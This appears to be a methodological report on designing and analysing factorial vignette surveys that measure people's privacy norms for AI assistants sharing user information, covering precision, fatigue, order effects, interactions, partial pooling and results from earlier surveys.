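If the researchers repeated the survey many times, the average would fall within the margin of error of the true value about 95% of the time. The 600 respondents produce 7,200 ratings, and the margin depends on how finely the researchers divide those ratings.

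| Average for | Number of averages | Ratings in each | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role and relationship | 20 | 360 | 3 |
| Role, relationship and purpose | 60 | 120 | 5 |
| Role, relationship, purpose and permission | 180 | 40 | 9 |
| All five factors (one vignette) | 720 | 10 | 19 |

The survey can therefore estimate fairly precisely how people judge a workplace assistant that shares something with a manager, averaged over purposes, permissions and types of information. Its estimate for a single vignette, such as the one in which the manager asks about Ruth's medicine, is much less precise. If that vignette averaged 50, the true value could easily be 35 or 65. A comparison between two single vignettes is even less certain, with a margin of error of 26 points.

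To reach a 5-point margin of error for every vignette, the researchers would need (1.96 × 30 / 5)² ≈ 139 ratings of each. For all 720 vignettes, that makes 139 × 720 = 100,080 ratings, or 8,340 respondents rating 12 vignettes each. Partial pooling, which estimates each context partly from similar ones, gives detailed estimates with fewer ratings.

These figures depend on several assumptions:

- **The respondents are a random sample** of the group whose norm the researchers want to know. The margin does not cover errors from recruiting the wrong people.
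- **The standard deviation is 30 for every vignette.** With 20, the margin for one vignette would be 12 points, and with 40 it would be 25. If the researchers had to estimate the standard deviation from the same ten ratings, the margin would rise from 19 to about 21.
- **Every vignette gets the same number of ratings.** Otherwise, chance differences in which vignettes people see add to the error in the broader averages.
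- **The ratings within each average are nearly independent.** A strict respondent gives low ratings throughout, so 12 ratings from her are worth less than 12 ratings from different people.

Treating ratings as independent is reasonable for a single vignette, because each person rates it at most once. It is also reasonable for the 20 combinations of role and relationship, because each person rates only 12 vignettes and rarely sees the same combination twice. Even if two ratings by the same person had a correlation of 0.3, the margin would rise only from 3.1 to about 3.3 points.

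The average of all 7,200 ratings is different because it includes all 12 of each person's ratings. The same correlation would double its margin of error from 0.7 to 1.4 points. Treischl and Wolbring report that 46% of studies from 2000 to 2004 ignored this problem in their statistical analysis, but only 5% of those from 2015 to 2018 did.

### Fatigue and the number of details

If each person rated 20 vignettes instead of 12, the survey would need only 5,004 respondents to reach the 5-point margin. The longer questionnaire is worthwhile only if people keep answering carefully.

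Sauer, Auspurg and colleagues (2011), in *The Application of Factorial Surveys in General Population Samples*, tested this with 1,634 adults in Germany, who judged whether the earnings of fictitious employees were fair. They randomly assigned each person 10, 20 or 30 vignettes, each with 5, 8 or 12 factors. They then predicted each rating from the vignette's details and treated a large gap between the predicted and actual ratings as a sign of inconsistency.

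The number of factors made no significant difference to consistency among people given 10 or 20 vignettes. Among those given 30, answers were less consistent with 12 factors than with 5, and people with less schooling were less consistent than others. Answers in the 30-vignette group became more consistent up to about the twelfth vignette, as people learned the task, and then less consistent until about the twenty-third. Older respondents were no less consistent than younger ones.

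Ruth's survey, with 5 factors and 12 vignettes, is well within the range that caused no trouble. It is also close to the average of nine vignettes per person in Treischl and Wolbring's review. She has some room to repeat a vignette to check whether answers are stable. However, the limits could be lower for an unfamiliar topic like hers, because few adults have thought about what an AI health coach may tell a coworker, whereas most have thought about fair pay.

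People can answer consistently even when they ignore some of the details in a vignette. Auspurg and colleagues gave 460 students vignettes about pay with either 5 or 12 factors. Students who saw 12 factors answered just as consistently, but they based their judgements on fewer of the details, so the measured effects of individual factors were smaller. A researcher who saw a weak effect of permission in a survey with many factors might wrongly conclude that people care little about it.

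Vignettes should also be short. Rettig and Blom (2024) measured attention in a panel drawn at random from the German population and found that it depended closely on the length of the question text. Deleting the answers of inattentive people instead would not be safe, because attention also varied with age, gender and education, so the remaining sample would probably represent the population less well.

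### The order of the details

In *First equals most important?*, Auspurg and Jäckle (2012) tested whether people judge the same employee differently when the details appear in a different order. About 300 German students each rated 20 vignettes, which listed 8 or 12 details in one of two orders.

With 12 details, the order changed the results. An employee's work experience was the fifth most important detail in one order and the eleventh in the other, and the effects of age, experience and time with the firm all differed significantly between the two orders. The pay gap between men and women that students implicitly treated as fair was 7.2% in one order and 0.7% in the other, but the effect of gender did not differ significantly. Auspurg and Jäckle expected details to have more weight when they came first, but they found no such pattern, so researchers cannot simply correct for position.

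With 8 details, the order made no significant difference unless students also had to say what a fair salary would be for each vignette. Asking about both personal approval and the perceived norm for every vignette could therefore create order effects that neither question would create alone. This is another reason to ask each question to a different half of the respondents.

Ruth's researchers can guard against order effects by randomising the order of the details in a vignette between respondents. This is easy in a table but awkward in running text, where each sentence has to follow from the last. Stantcheva summarises an experiment that found no difference between vignettes in text and in tables. Treischl and Wolbring discuss another, in which fewer people refused to answer when they saw tables, especially among those with less education.

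### Odd scenarios, round numbers and striking details

The students in Auspurg and colleagues' experiment also based their judgements on fewer details when they saw implausible vignettes, so one strange scenario can affect more than its own rating. Stantcheva cites a study of comments on a 2008 German pay survey in which many respondents thought that some of the employees described were unrealistic. Before the main survey, Ruth's researchers could ask a small group to mark any vignette they find hard to believe. If many people mark the tutor that knows her savings, the researchers can add a sentence explaining how the subject came up.

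Even when vignettes are believable, people do not give finely graded answers. In *Scaling Level of Responses, Heaping and Censoring in Factorial Surveys*, Lang (2020) examined ratings from the 2008 survey, where people could choose any whole number from −100 (pay much too low) to 100 (much too high). About 35% of ratings were exactly "just", and another 20% were either −100 or 100. As many as 65% of respondents used only multiples of ten.

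Strong convictions also push ratings to the ends of the scale. In an inheritance tax survey that Lang describes, 22% of respondents rated the tax as much too high in at least four of their five vignettes. People who think an AI should never pass on anything about its user would rate all of Ruth's vignettes at 0. If half the respondents chose 0 and half chose 100, the average would be 50, a rating that nobody gave. The standard deviation would be 50 rather than 30, and the margin for a single vignette would grow to 31 points.

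A gap of 10 points may not always mean the same thing either. Lang asked 225 students to rate internships one at a time and also to rate how far apart pairs of internships were. If equal gaps on the scale always meant equal differences in opinion, the differences between a student's single ratings would correlate perfectly with their direct comparisons. The average correlation was 0.45, and it was below zero for 11% of the students. The order of two average ratings is therefore easier to trust than the exact distance between them.

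Lang's explanation is that people look at the most striking details first and consider the rest only if those do not settle the matter. One of Ruth's respondents might check permission first, give a 0 whenever Ruth has asked for privacy, and read on only in the other vignettes. Purpose would then have no effect in a third of the vignettes and a large effect in the rest. An equation that adds up the effects of the details would give purpose the same moderate effect in every vignette, which is wrong in both cases. This is another reason to keep interactions separate in the design.

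Respondents tend to notice a detail more when it varies more from one vignette to the next. In Ruth's survey, the asker has five levels and purpose has only three, so the design itself could make the asker seem more important.

### What the vignettes leave out

Respondents fill gaps in a vignette just as they did in the pollster's question. They may assume that a doctor will keep Ruth's information confidential and that a coworker will repeat it. The survey would then partly measure beliefs about gossip, which researchers would report as a norm about coworkers.

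Treischl and Wolbring describe an experiment by Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey that compared three remedies. Asking people to think of the scenario as abstract did not work. Stating the missing details helped only with those details. The most effective remedy was to present the varied detail as the result of chance, such as a lottery. This is hard to do in Ruth's case because managers are not chosen by lottery. The researchers could instead state in every vignette that the asker will not pass the information on, or vary this as a sixth factor.

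The vignettes also present as fact what a real AI system would have to infer. In the first one, it is certain that the asker is Ruth's manager and wants to help her. A real assistant receives a message from an account with the manager's name on it, and the reason given in the message may be false. A high rating for the vignette does not show what the assistant should do when it is only 70% sure the reason is true.

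People may not judge uncertain cases by averaging their ratings of the certain ones. With the earlier ratings of 70 for sick leave and 10 for curiosity, averaging would give a rating of 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 10 = 52 for sharing when the assistant is 70% sure of sick leave. But people might think that an assistant with any serious doubt should ask Ruth first, and rate sharing without asking near 10.

To find out, the researchers would have to put the uncertainty into the vignettes, for example by adding a factor with three levels: the AI has confirmed the reason, thinks it is probably true, or cannot tell. The universe would grow to 2,160 vignettes, and even 10 ratings for each would take 1,800 respondents.

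The AI in Ruth's vignettes also has only one possible action, sharing the information. Researchers therefore can't tell from a low rating whether respondents would rather have it refuse, ask Ruth or give a vaguer answer, such as "she is unwell". In the experiment with nine versions of each message, people often accepted a vague message and rejected a detailed one. To learn which response people prefer, the researchers would have to vary what the AI does as well as who asks.

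## Turning ratings into an estimate for each context

Ruth's researchers have only ten ratings for each vignette, so their margin of error is about 19 points, which is too wide for most decisions about what an AI system may do. A statistical model can narrow the margin by using the ratings of similar contexts, but it can also produce precise estimates that are wrong.

### The parts of a rating

A smaller invented survey shows how such a model works. Respondents rate how acceptable it is for an AI assistant to share each of two types of information with each of two recipients.

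| | Doctor | Manager | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health information | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Calendar details | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Average | 65 | 45 | 55 |

The model treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + factor effects + interaction + respondent term + error

Suppose one respondent gives a rating of 15 for sharing health information with the manager. The model divides her rating as follows:

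- The overall average is 55.
- The factor effects are −10 for the manager, whose vignettes average 45, and −5 for health information, which averages 50.
- The interaction is −20. The overall average and the factor effects add up to 40, but the average for this combination is 20.
- The respondent term is how far her ratings tend to lie above or below other people's. She is 12 points stricter than average, so it is −12.
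- The error is what remains. The other terms add up to 8, so it is +7.

The error includes response error. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) offer a correction for it in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*. Verneuer-Emre and colleagues recommend a model with a respondent term, called a multilevel model, whenever each person rates several vignettes.

### Why main effects are not norms for a context

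Many analyses leave out the interaction and add up only the factor effects. This additive model makes large errors in the invented survey:

| Context | Actual average | Additive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Health information to a doctor | 80 | 55 + 10 − 5 = 60 |
| Health information to a manager | 20 | 55 − 10 − 5 = 40 |
| Calendar details to a doctor | 50 | 55 + 10 + 5 = 70 |
| Calendar details to a manager | 70 | 55 − 10 + 5 = 50 |

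The additive model's prediction for sharing health information with a manager is twice the actual figure, and its prediction for sharing calendar details with a manager is 20 points too low. The model also ranks sharing calendar details with a doctor first, although respondents approve most of sharing health information with a doctor. More respondents would not fix these errors, because respondents want each recipient to get the information that suits the recipient's role, and the additive model lacks the interaction needed to represent this norm.

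The size of an interaction is the difference between two effects. Replacing the doctor with the manager lowers approval by 60 points for health information and raises it by 20 points for calendar details, so the interaction is 80 points. *Prominence Perceptions as a Heuristic in Contexts of Low Information* (2023) applies the same definition to elections, comparing the effect of a candidate's income for more prominent candidates with its effect for less prominent ones.

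Interactions can be hard to read in regression output because the software usually reports each effect relative to a reference level that the researcher picks. The row for "manager" shows −60 if the reference level is health information and +20 if it is calendar details, even though the data and the predictions are identical. Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2019), in *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments*, found this problem in published comparisons between groups of respondents and recommended reporting marginal means instead.

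### How averages depend on the mix of scenarios

Let Y(a, s) be respondents' average rating of the vignette with level a of one factor and combination s of all the others. Let w(s) be the share of vignettes with combination s. The marginal mean of level a is then:

M(a) = Σ w(s) × Y(a, s)

The main effect of moving from level a to level b is the difference between two marginal means, calculated with the same shares:

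M(b) − M(a) = Σ w(s) × [Y(b, s) − Y(a, s)]

Political scientists call this the average marginal component effect. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) describes it as the effect of changing one attribute while "holding all other attributes fixed", averaged over the mix of those other attributes.

The researcher chooses that mix. If a share h of the invented vignettes is about health information, the main effect of replacing the doctor with the manager is −60h + 20(1 − h) points:

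| Share about health information | Main effect of "manager" |
|---|---|
| 50% | −20 |
| 25% | 0 |
| 10% | +12 |

The same respondents with the same opinions could therefore appear to distrust managers, to prefer them, or not to care who receives the information.

This happened in a 2016 US survey in which 1,583 people chose between pairs of imaginary political candidates. The survey was a conjoint experiment, which varies details at random like a factorial vignette survey but usually asks for a choice instead of a rating. Being female lowered a congressional candidate's chance of being chosen by only 0.09 percentage points. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, pointed out that the mix of candidates was unrealistic. Two-thirds of the imaginary Republicans were neutral or pro-choice on abortion, compared with 3 of 296 real Republican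 legislators.

Being female raised a candidate's chance by 5.69 points when the candidates had the characteristics of real Democratic legislators, but lowered it by 1.98 points when they had those of real Republicans. These figures come from surveys simulated with a model of the original answers. Reweighting the original answers gave effects in the same directions, but with much more uncertainty. For presidential candidates, the mix of characteristics hardly mattered because gender interacted little with the other details.

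A main effect near zero is therefore weak evidence that a factor is irrelevant. Ham, Imai and Janson (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis*, developed a test of whether a factor matters in any way, including through interactions, and applied it to the same congressional data. If gender made no difference, chance would produce a result at least as strong as the one observed about 90% of the time for the main effect (p ≈ 0.9), but only about 3% of the time for the new test (p ≈ 0.03).

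They also examined a survey in which 1,396 Americans chose which of two immigrants to admit. When they tested for a difference between Mexican and European immigrants, the p-value was 0.27 using the main effect and 0.042 using the new test. It was 0.082 when the new test ignored interactions, so interactions explain only part of the improvement.

Analyses of surveys about AI may miss similar patterns. Tran and colleagues found no significant main effect of who received people's ChatGPT conversations or for what purpose. Their main model included no interactions between vignette details, and the only interactions they tested involved respondents' general attitudes to privacy. People may have approved of a hospital using the conversations to assess mental health but not for advertising, and felt the opposite about a technology company. A model with only main effects could miss this completely.

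### Choosing which interactions to include

Including every interaction becomes difficult as factors are added. *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity*, published in 2018, left such models to future research because their complexity "increases substantially with each new factor". Ruth's five factors require 14 numbers for the factor effects, 77 for interactions between two factors, and 628 for interactions between three or more. With the overall average, the total is 720, one for each vignette. A model with all 720 numbers would reproduce each vignette's average of ten ratings.

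Interactions are also harder to measure than main effects. With a standard deviation of 30 and all 7,200 ratings, these are the approximate margins of error:

| Comparison | Ratings in each average | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor against manager | 1,440 | 2 |
| Whether that difference changes between two types of information | 360 | 6 |
| Whether that change itself differs between two purposes | 120 | 15 |

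Ruth's survey would easily detect the 80-point interaction in the invented example, but it could miss a 10-point interaction among three factors.

Testing many interactions also produces false discoveries. If none of the 77 two-factor terms were real, testing each at the usual 5% level would still produce about four significant results on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each result would need a p-value below 0.00065. This prevents most false discoveries but misses many real interactions. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict because it limits the expected share of false discoveries among the significant results.

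Leeper and colleagues recommend an omnibus F-test, which checks whether a whole set of interactions improves the model. *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* (Wang, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports Liu and Shiraito's warning that this test produces too many false positives when there are many terms and few respondents. Liu and Shiraito compared three corrections on simulated data and preferred adaptive shrinkage, which pulls uncertain estimates towards zero, for cases where little is known in advance about which effects exist.

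Ruth's researchers have good theoretical reasons to expect some interactions, such as the one between asker and information type. They should name these before seeing the data and include them whether or not they are significant. They can look for other interactions in one half of the data and estimate any they find using the other half. De la Cuesta and colleagues use a similar split to simplify their models without biasing the estimates.

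### Partial pooling

A designer mainly needs to know how acceptable an act is in each context, which doesn't require reaching a conclusion about every interaction. Partial pooling estimates acceptability by combining a context's average rating with a prediction from similar contexts. Gelman and Hill's textbook chapter *Multilevel Linear Models* describes it as a compromise between ignoring differences between groups and estimating each group separately.

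Suppose a coworker asks Ruth's workplace assistant about her appointments so that he can help while she is ill, and Ruth has never said whether the assistant may share them. The ten ratings of this vignette average 35, but the model predicts 55 from similar contexts. The ratings have a standard deviation of 30. The true averages of contexts typically lie about 10 points from the model's predictions, which is also a standard deviation. The weight on the context's own average is:

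weight = 10² / (10² + 30²/10) = 100 / 190 ≈ 0.53

The estimate is then 0.53 × 35 + 0.47 × 55, or about 44.5. Its margin of error is 13 points instead of 19. As the number of ratings grows, the context's own average counts for more:

| Ratings averaging 35 | Weight on them | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 53 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 44.5 |
| 40 | 0.82 | 39 |
| 139 | 0.94 | 36 |

Partial pooling helps most when each context has few ratings and the model predicts well. In this example, the typical error would be about 9.5 points using only the ten ratings and 10 points using only the prediction, but about 7 using both. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, also recommend partial pooling as an alternative to corrections for multiple comparisons. Those corrections widen the intervals around the estimates without moving the estimates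 themselves. Partial pooling moves the estimates towards each other, so fewer stand out by chance.

The method can also hide a real exception. Suppose Ruth has asked the AI to keep her location private, and ratings of similar contexts predict an average approval of 20 for revealing it. But people make an exception for a doctor who is trying to help her while she is ill, and the true average approval for telling the doctor is 70. Even if the ten ratings average 70, the estimate is only about 46. An assistant that required at least 50 would refuse to tell the doctor where she is. It would take 81 ratings with the same average to raise the estimate to 65.

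A more accurate model can make this error worse. Breheny explains in lecture notes on Bayesian modelling that the more accurately a model fits the groups, the more heavily it should pull outliers towards its predictions. If contexts typically lay only 5 points from their predictions, the estimate for the doctor would fall to about 31.

Researchers can look for such exceptions by comparing each context's own average with its prediction. A 50-point gap is 3.6 times the typical gap (√190 ≈ 13.8 points). If the gaps follow a bell curve, a survey of 720 contexts has about a one in five chance of containing at least one gap this large. The researchers should therefore collect more ratings for that context before accepting 46.

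The prediction must also come from a suitable model. In the smaller survey, the additive model predicted 40 for sharing health information with a manager. If ten ratings averaged 20, partial pooling with the same weights would give about 29, keeping nearly half of the additive model's error.

### Differences between respondents

Random assignment spreads strict respondents evenly across contexts, so the respondent term mainly improves precision. If two ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.3, accounting for that person's general strictness reduces the standard deviation from 30 to about 25 points at best, and the margin of error for ten ratings from 19 to about 16 points.

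The term does not correct for differences in how much of the scale people use. One respondent might rate the doctor at 60 and the manager at 40, while another rates them at 100 and 0. Both prefer the doctor, but the second contributes five times as much to the average difference. Researchers could rescale everyone's ratings to have the same average and spread, but this would also remove real disagreement. A person who considers all 12 of her vignettes unacceptable would end up with the same average as someone who accepts them all.

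Another remedy is to have everyone rate the same few anchoring vignettes. Verneuer-Emre and colleagues describe their use in health surveys, where people may interpret the questions differently. The method assumes that people see the same thing in an anchoring vignette and differ only in how they use the scale. That is plausible for a description of someone's knee pain, but less so for one of an AI sharing a secret, because people may really disagree about whether it was wrong.

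Respondents can also differ in how much each detail matters to them. Jasso estimates an equation for each respondent, another to explain why these equations differ, and a third to examine the consequences of those differences. Ruth's survey collects too few ratings per person to estimate separate equations. Even without interactions, each respondent's equation would have 15 unknown numbers, and each person gives only 12 ratings. The researchers would have to drop some factors, show each person more vignettes, or partially pool the equations across people. *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022) estimates separate main effects and two-factor interactions for each of several groups of respondents, rather than for each individual.

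### Predicting contexts that the model has not seen

A complicated model can fit the data it was fitted to well by reproducing chance variation. To check for this, researchers can set aside all the ratings for some contexts, fit the model to the rest and predict the missing averages. Setting aside only scattered ratings would make the test too easy, because the model would still be fitted to other ratings of the same contexts.

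Suppose Ruth's researchers set aside 72 vignettes to compare three models. Each average the models try to predict comes from only ten ratings, so even a perfect model would typically miss by about 9.5 points. The researchers can remove this error by subtracting squares. For example, if a model typically misses by 13.8 points, its own error is about √(13.8² − 9.5²) ≈ 10 points. The results below are invented.

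| Model | Typical miss | Typical miss without chance variation in the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| The overall average for every context | 20 | 18 |
| Factor effects only | 17 | 14 |
| Factor effects and two-factor interactions | 13.8 | 10 |

The interactions are worth including because they improve the predictions. The last figure is also the 10-point spread needed for partial pooling. If the researchers had assumed a spread of 5, they would have pulled every context's estimate too strongly towards its prediction.

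Leaving out scattered contexts is still a fairly easy test, because the model has been fitted to very similar ones. A designer might want to apply the results to a combination that the survey barely covered, such as a health coach answering a coworker. To test how well the model predicts ratings for such a combination, the researchers could leave out all 36 vignettes with it. They should also look at the largest prediction errors, since a model with a good overall score can still be badly wrong about an emergency.

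### What to publish

For each context, a report should give the estimate, its interval and the full distribution of ratings. An entry for the coworker who asks about Ruth's appointments might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Judgement | Personal approval, from 0 to 100 |
| Ratings | 0, 0, 10, 20, 20, 30, 40, 60, 70, 100 |
| Average of these ratings | 35 (95% interval: 16 to 54) |
| Prediction from similar contexts | 55 |
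| Partially pooled estimate | 44.5 (95% interval: 31 to 58) |

The individual ratings show that two people found the disclosure completely unacceptable and one found it completely acceptable. From the estimate of 44.5 alone, readers would infer mild disapproval, which only one or two of the ten people expressed. Printing the average and the prediction next to the estimate also lets readers see how far partial pooling moved the estimate and judge whether the context might be an exception.

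Researchers need to state the mix of scenarios behind any marginal mean or main effect they report. De la Cuesta and colleagues reviewed conjoint studies in political science journals from 2014 to 2018 and found that 88% gave every level equal weight. Fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason for their choice. If researchers publish the figures for every context, a company whose assistant mostly receives calendar requests can calculate averages that fit its own users.

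## What surveys have found about role, relationship and purpose

Surveys of real respondents have produced different results on how much context matters. In some, whether people accept a disclosure depends heavily on whether the information suits the recipient. In the main survey of ChatGPT users, acceptance barely changed with who received their conversations or why. The results differ partly because of which levels the researchers chose and how they presented them.

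### Mobile apps and social media

Martin and Shilton ran two surveys of Americans, each in four rounds between May 2013 and February 2014. In one, 976 people judged apps that used their data for targeted advertising, and in the other, 949 judged apps that tracked them. Each person rated 40 vignettes, for about 77,000 ratings in all. The original scale ran from −100 to 100, so the estimates in the table are halved to fit a scale from 0 to 100.

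| Detail | Compared with | Effect in the advertising survey | Effect in the tracking survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's images | Demographic data | −39 | −15 |
| The user's contact list | Demographic data | −35 | −11 |
| The user's location | Demographic data | −7 | −4 |
| Selling the data to a data exchange | Showing the user later advertisements | Not varied | −24 |
| Advertising to the user's friends | Showing the user later advertisements | Not varied | −11 |
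| A third party | The app's maker | −0.5 | −3 |
| A banking app | A shopping app | −5 | −4 |

People cared most about the type of data and what happened to it after it was collected. They cared little about who collected it, but the only collectors in the survey were companies: the app's maker, the app store, the wireless provider or a third party. None of these has the kind of personal tie to the user that a partner or a manager has.

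Most types of app also had little effect on their own, but they interacted with the type of data, because people judged whether the data suited the app. Using location to target advertisements raised ratings for weather and navigation apps but lowered them for games and social networks. Using information about friends raised ratings for games and social networks but lowered them for banking and symptom-checking apps.

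The largest effects were also fairly stable across rounds. Selling data to an exchange lowered ratings by 22 to 25 points in every round. By contrast, using data from the accelerometer, which detects a phone's movement, had no significant effect in May 2013 but lowered ratings by 8 points in August. Martin and Shilton suggest that people had become more aware of this type of data or more sensitive about it.

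In Martin and Nissenbaum's survey, a person's general concern about privacy mattered relatively little. Even respondents classed as "unconcerned" thought that, on average, the vignettes failed to meet their privacy expectations, and people with different levels of concern largely agreed on what counted as a violation. This agreement makes it more plausible that the ratings reflect shared norms and not only personal taste.

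A 2019 survey of 350 American Facebook users found much smaller effects. Each person rated 35 vignettes in which researchers collected their posts. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the research about 4 points more appropriate when the researchers asked for consent in advance than when they never told the user. The researchers' field changed the rating by at most 2 points, and the purpose had no significant effect on appropriateness, although some purposes caused slightly more concern.

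### Smart home assistants

The clearest evidence about relationships comes from a survey about voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa. For *Privacy Norms for Smart Home Personal Assistants* (2021), Abdi, Zhan and colleagues recruited 1,738 people, about half of whom used such an assistant. Each person saw 24 of 120 scenarios and rated a list of recipients or conditions for each on a five-point scale, giving about 168 ratings per person.

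The table shows how often people found sharing acceptable, excluding neutral answers and averaged over all types of data. The scenarios about people were separate from those about organisations.

| Recipient | Acceptable (%) |
|---|---|
| The user's partner | 71 |
| Housekeeper | 28 |
| Neighbours | 13 |
| Visitors in general | 12 |
| Provider of a voice app unrelated to the data | 20 |
| Advertising agency | 14 |

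People were generally more willing to share with those closer to the user. In a regression that controlled for the type of data and the respondent's characteristics, the odds of acceptance were about 26 times as high for a partner as for a visitor, and 6 times as high for a housemate as for a visitor. Stating a purpose for sharing with another person multiplied the odds by only about 1.5.

Abdi and colleagues also compared "relevant" voice apps, which need the data to do their job, such as an email app that reads messages aloud, with "non-relevant" ones, such as a music app that collects the same messages. The odds of acceptance were five times as high for relevant apps. Both kinds of app send data to outside companies, so the difference comes from how well the information matches the company's function. Martin and Shilton found the same pattern with location and navigation apps.

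The recipient was the most influential factor in this survey but one of the least influential in Martin and Shilton's. The two results are compatible because a factor's importance depends on the levels a survey gives it, and a partner and a passing visitor differ far more than an app's maker and an app store. Neither survey therefore shows whether the recipient matters more than the purpose in general.

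The way Abdi and colleagues displayed the options probably made some differences larger. Respondents rated ten relationships in a single list, so they could easily compare a partner with a neighbour. The same effect may appear in the ratings of organisations. People found sharing less acceptable when they knew the purpose but had no protection than when the scenario mentioned neither, perhaps because the "no condition" option was listed beside protections such as being able to delete the data.

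The regression also has no respondent term, even though each person gave many ratings, so its p-values are too low. This matters little for the difference between partners and visitors, but it makes the smallest effects doubtful.

### Conversations with ChatGPT

Tran and colleagues asked 300 American ChatGPT users to imagine that someone had shared their conversations. Each person read 30 vignettes and rated, from 0 to 100, how appropriate the use of the data was and how much it would concern them. This gave 9,000 judgements on each question.

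The vignettes varied seven factors: the recipient (seven levels), its location (three), the purpose (eight), the content of the conversations (five), whether the user had been asked or informed (three), whether the conversations were anonymised (two), and whether identifying details had been removed (two). In one possible vignette, a charitable foundation in China receives the user's conversations about health to personalise advertising. The user does not know about this, and the conversations still contain identifying details.

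The average rating was 38 for appropriateness and 67 for concern. These are some of the estimated effects:

| Detail | Compared with | Appropriateness | Concern | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User not informed | User asked for consent in advance | −4.2 | +2.4 | Both |
| User informed | User asked for consent in advance | −0.4 | +0.2 | Neither |
| Identifying details left in | Identifying details removed | −2.0 | +2.3 | Both |
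| Conversations not anonymised | Conversations anonymised | −1.4 | +1.1 | Appropriateness only |
| Large technology company | Hospital | +1.3 | +0.2 | Neither |
| Personalising advertising | Improving users' experience with AI | −0.7 | +0.1 | Neither |
| Conversations about health | All conversations | −0.4 | +1.3 | Neither |

Location had no significant effect on concern either. Tran and colleagues report that it had no significant effect on appropriateness, but their table repeats two of the recipient rows where the location figures should be.

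One paper concludes that users judge the sharing of chatbot data by procedural safeguards, including informed consent. But participants rated sharing almost the same when the user was informed as when she was asked for consent. The significant difference was between being asked and not being informed at all, so the result supports notice more clearly than it supports consent. The vignettes also state only that the user was asked, not whether she agreed, so some participants may have imagined that she refused.

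The evidence that anonymisation affects appropriateness is weak. The printed p-value is below 0.001, but the reported t-statistic of −2.36 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02. With more than 20 comparisons in the model, at least one result this strong could easily occur by chance.

Even the clearly significant effects are small. When a US hospital receives all of the user's conversations to improve users' experience with AI, the model predicts a rating of about 41 with every safeguard in place and about 34 with none, so a designer who set a threshold at 50 would reject both.

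The next table gives the largest gap between any two levels of each factor, again on a scale from 0 to 100. "Purpose or use" means the type of app in Martin and Shilton's advertising survey and what happened to the data in their tracking survey.

| Survey | Recipient | Purpose or use | Information type | Notice or consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin and Shilton, advertising | 0.5 | 5 | 45 | Not varied |
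| Martin and Shilton, tracking | 3 | 24 | 15 | Not varied |
| Facebook users | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Tran and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The last two rows are very similar, but they also come from similar surveys. Tran and colleagues adapted several factors from the Facebook survey and used the same two questions. The similar results could mean that people in both surveys cared little about context. They could also mean that this design makes the effects of context look small.

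### Why recipient and purpose seemed not to matter

Low statistical power is unlikely to explain the missing main effects. Each type of recipient appeared in about 1,286 vignettes (9,000 / 7). With the reported standard errors of just over 1 point, the survey had about an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two recipients. The 95% intervals for the recipients, purposes and types of content also exclude any difference of more than 4 points from the comparison level. If people had judged hospitals 10 points more favourably than technology companies on average, the survey would almost certainly have detected it.

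Statistical power helps explain the contrast between safeguards and the other factors. Anonymisation has only two levels, so each appeared in about 4,500 vignettes, and the standard error of its effect was about half as large as those for recipients. Its effect of 1.4 points was therefore statistically significant, while the 1.3-point difference between a technology company and a hospital was not, so the data don't show that anonymisation matters more than the recipient.

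#### A general objection to sharing

Tran and colleagues suggest that participants may have objected to any sharing of their conversations, whoever received them. Some of their data fit this idea. In the same survey, 82% of participants described chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, even though nearly half had discussed their health with ChatGPT.

General attitudes also predicted the ratings in Tran and colleagues' survey. People who scored 10 points higher on trust in websites rated the vignettes about 2 points more appropriate. Martin and Shilton found nearly the same relationship for trust in mobile apps. Tran and colleagues' participants therefore cannot have been answering at random. Their general attitudes seem to have influenced their ratings much as they did for Martin and Shilton's respondents, but they seem to have paid much less attention to the details of the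 vignettes.

Other answers show that the participants did care about purpose. Tran and colleagues asked them directly how willing they would be to have their chat history used to improve various services. Average willingness was 48 for search results but only 27 for the popularity of their own social media posts. This is a difference of 21 points, compared with less than 2 points between purposes in the vignettes. Willingness is a different judgement from appropriateness, and purposes are easier to compare in a short list. Even so, a uniform objection to sharing cannot fully explain why purpose made so little difference in the vignettes.

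#### Levels that miss what users care about

The levels may also have been too similar in the respects that matter to users. In every vignette, an institution receives the user's conversations with a chatbot. The user is not a patient at the hospital, so under contextual integrity, sending the conversations there could breach the same norm as sending them to an insurance company.

Abdi and colleagues found large differences when they compared partners with visitors, or apps that needed the data with apps that did not. Tran and colleagues made neither kind of comparison. Their result is good evidence that people draw few distinctions between these institutions on average, but little evidence about whether people would distinguish their doctor from their manager.

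#### Fatigue and skimming

Participants answered two questions about each of 30 vignettes and may have tired over the 60 judgements, as people seemed to in the German survey of fair pay. But Martin and Shilton found large effects with 40 vignettes per person, so a long survey does not necessarily hide the effects of context.

Martin and Shilton also report that fatigue was not a factor, but they only checked whether people gave higher or lower ratings towards the end. Tired respondents who ignore the vignettes' details can still give the same average rating, so a better test would check whether those details had smaller effects on ratings in later vignettes.

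Some evidence suggests that Tran and colleagues' participants skimmed. In a pilot with 25 people, the researchers required at least five seconds on each vignette, but they dropped the rule because it noticeably lengthened the survey and made participants like it less. Each vignette has about 60 words, so a five-second minimum should have made little difference if people were already reading carefully. However, the pilot was small, and people who have learned the template only need to find the phrases that change.

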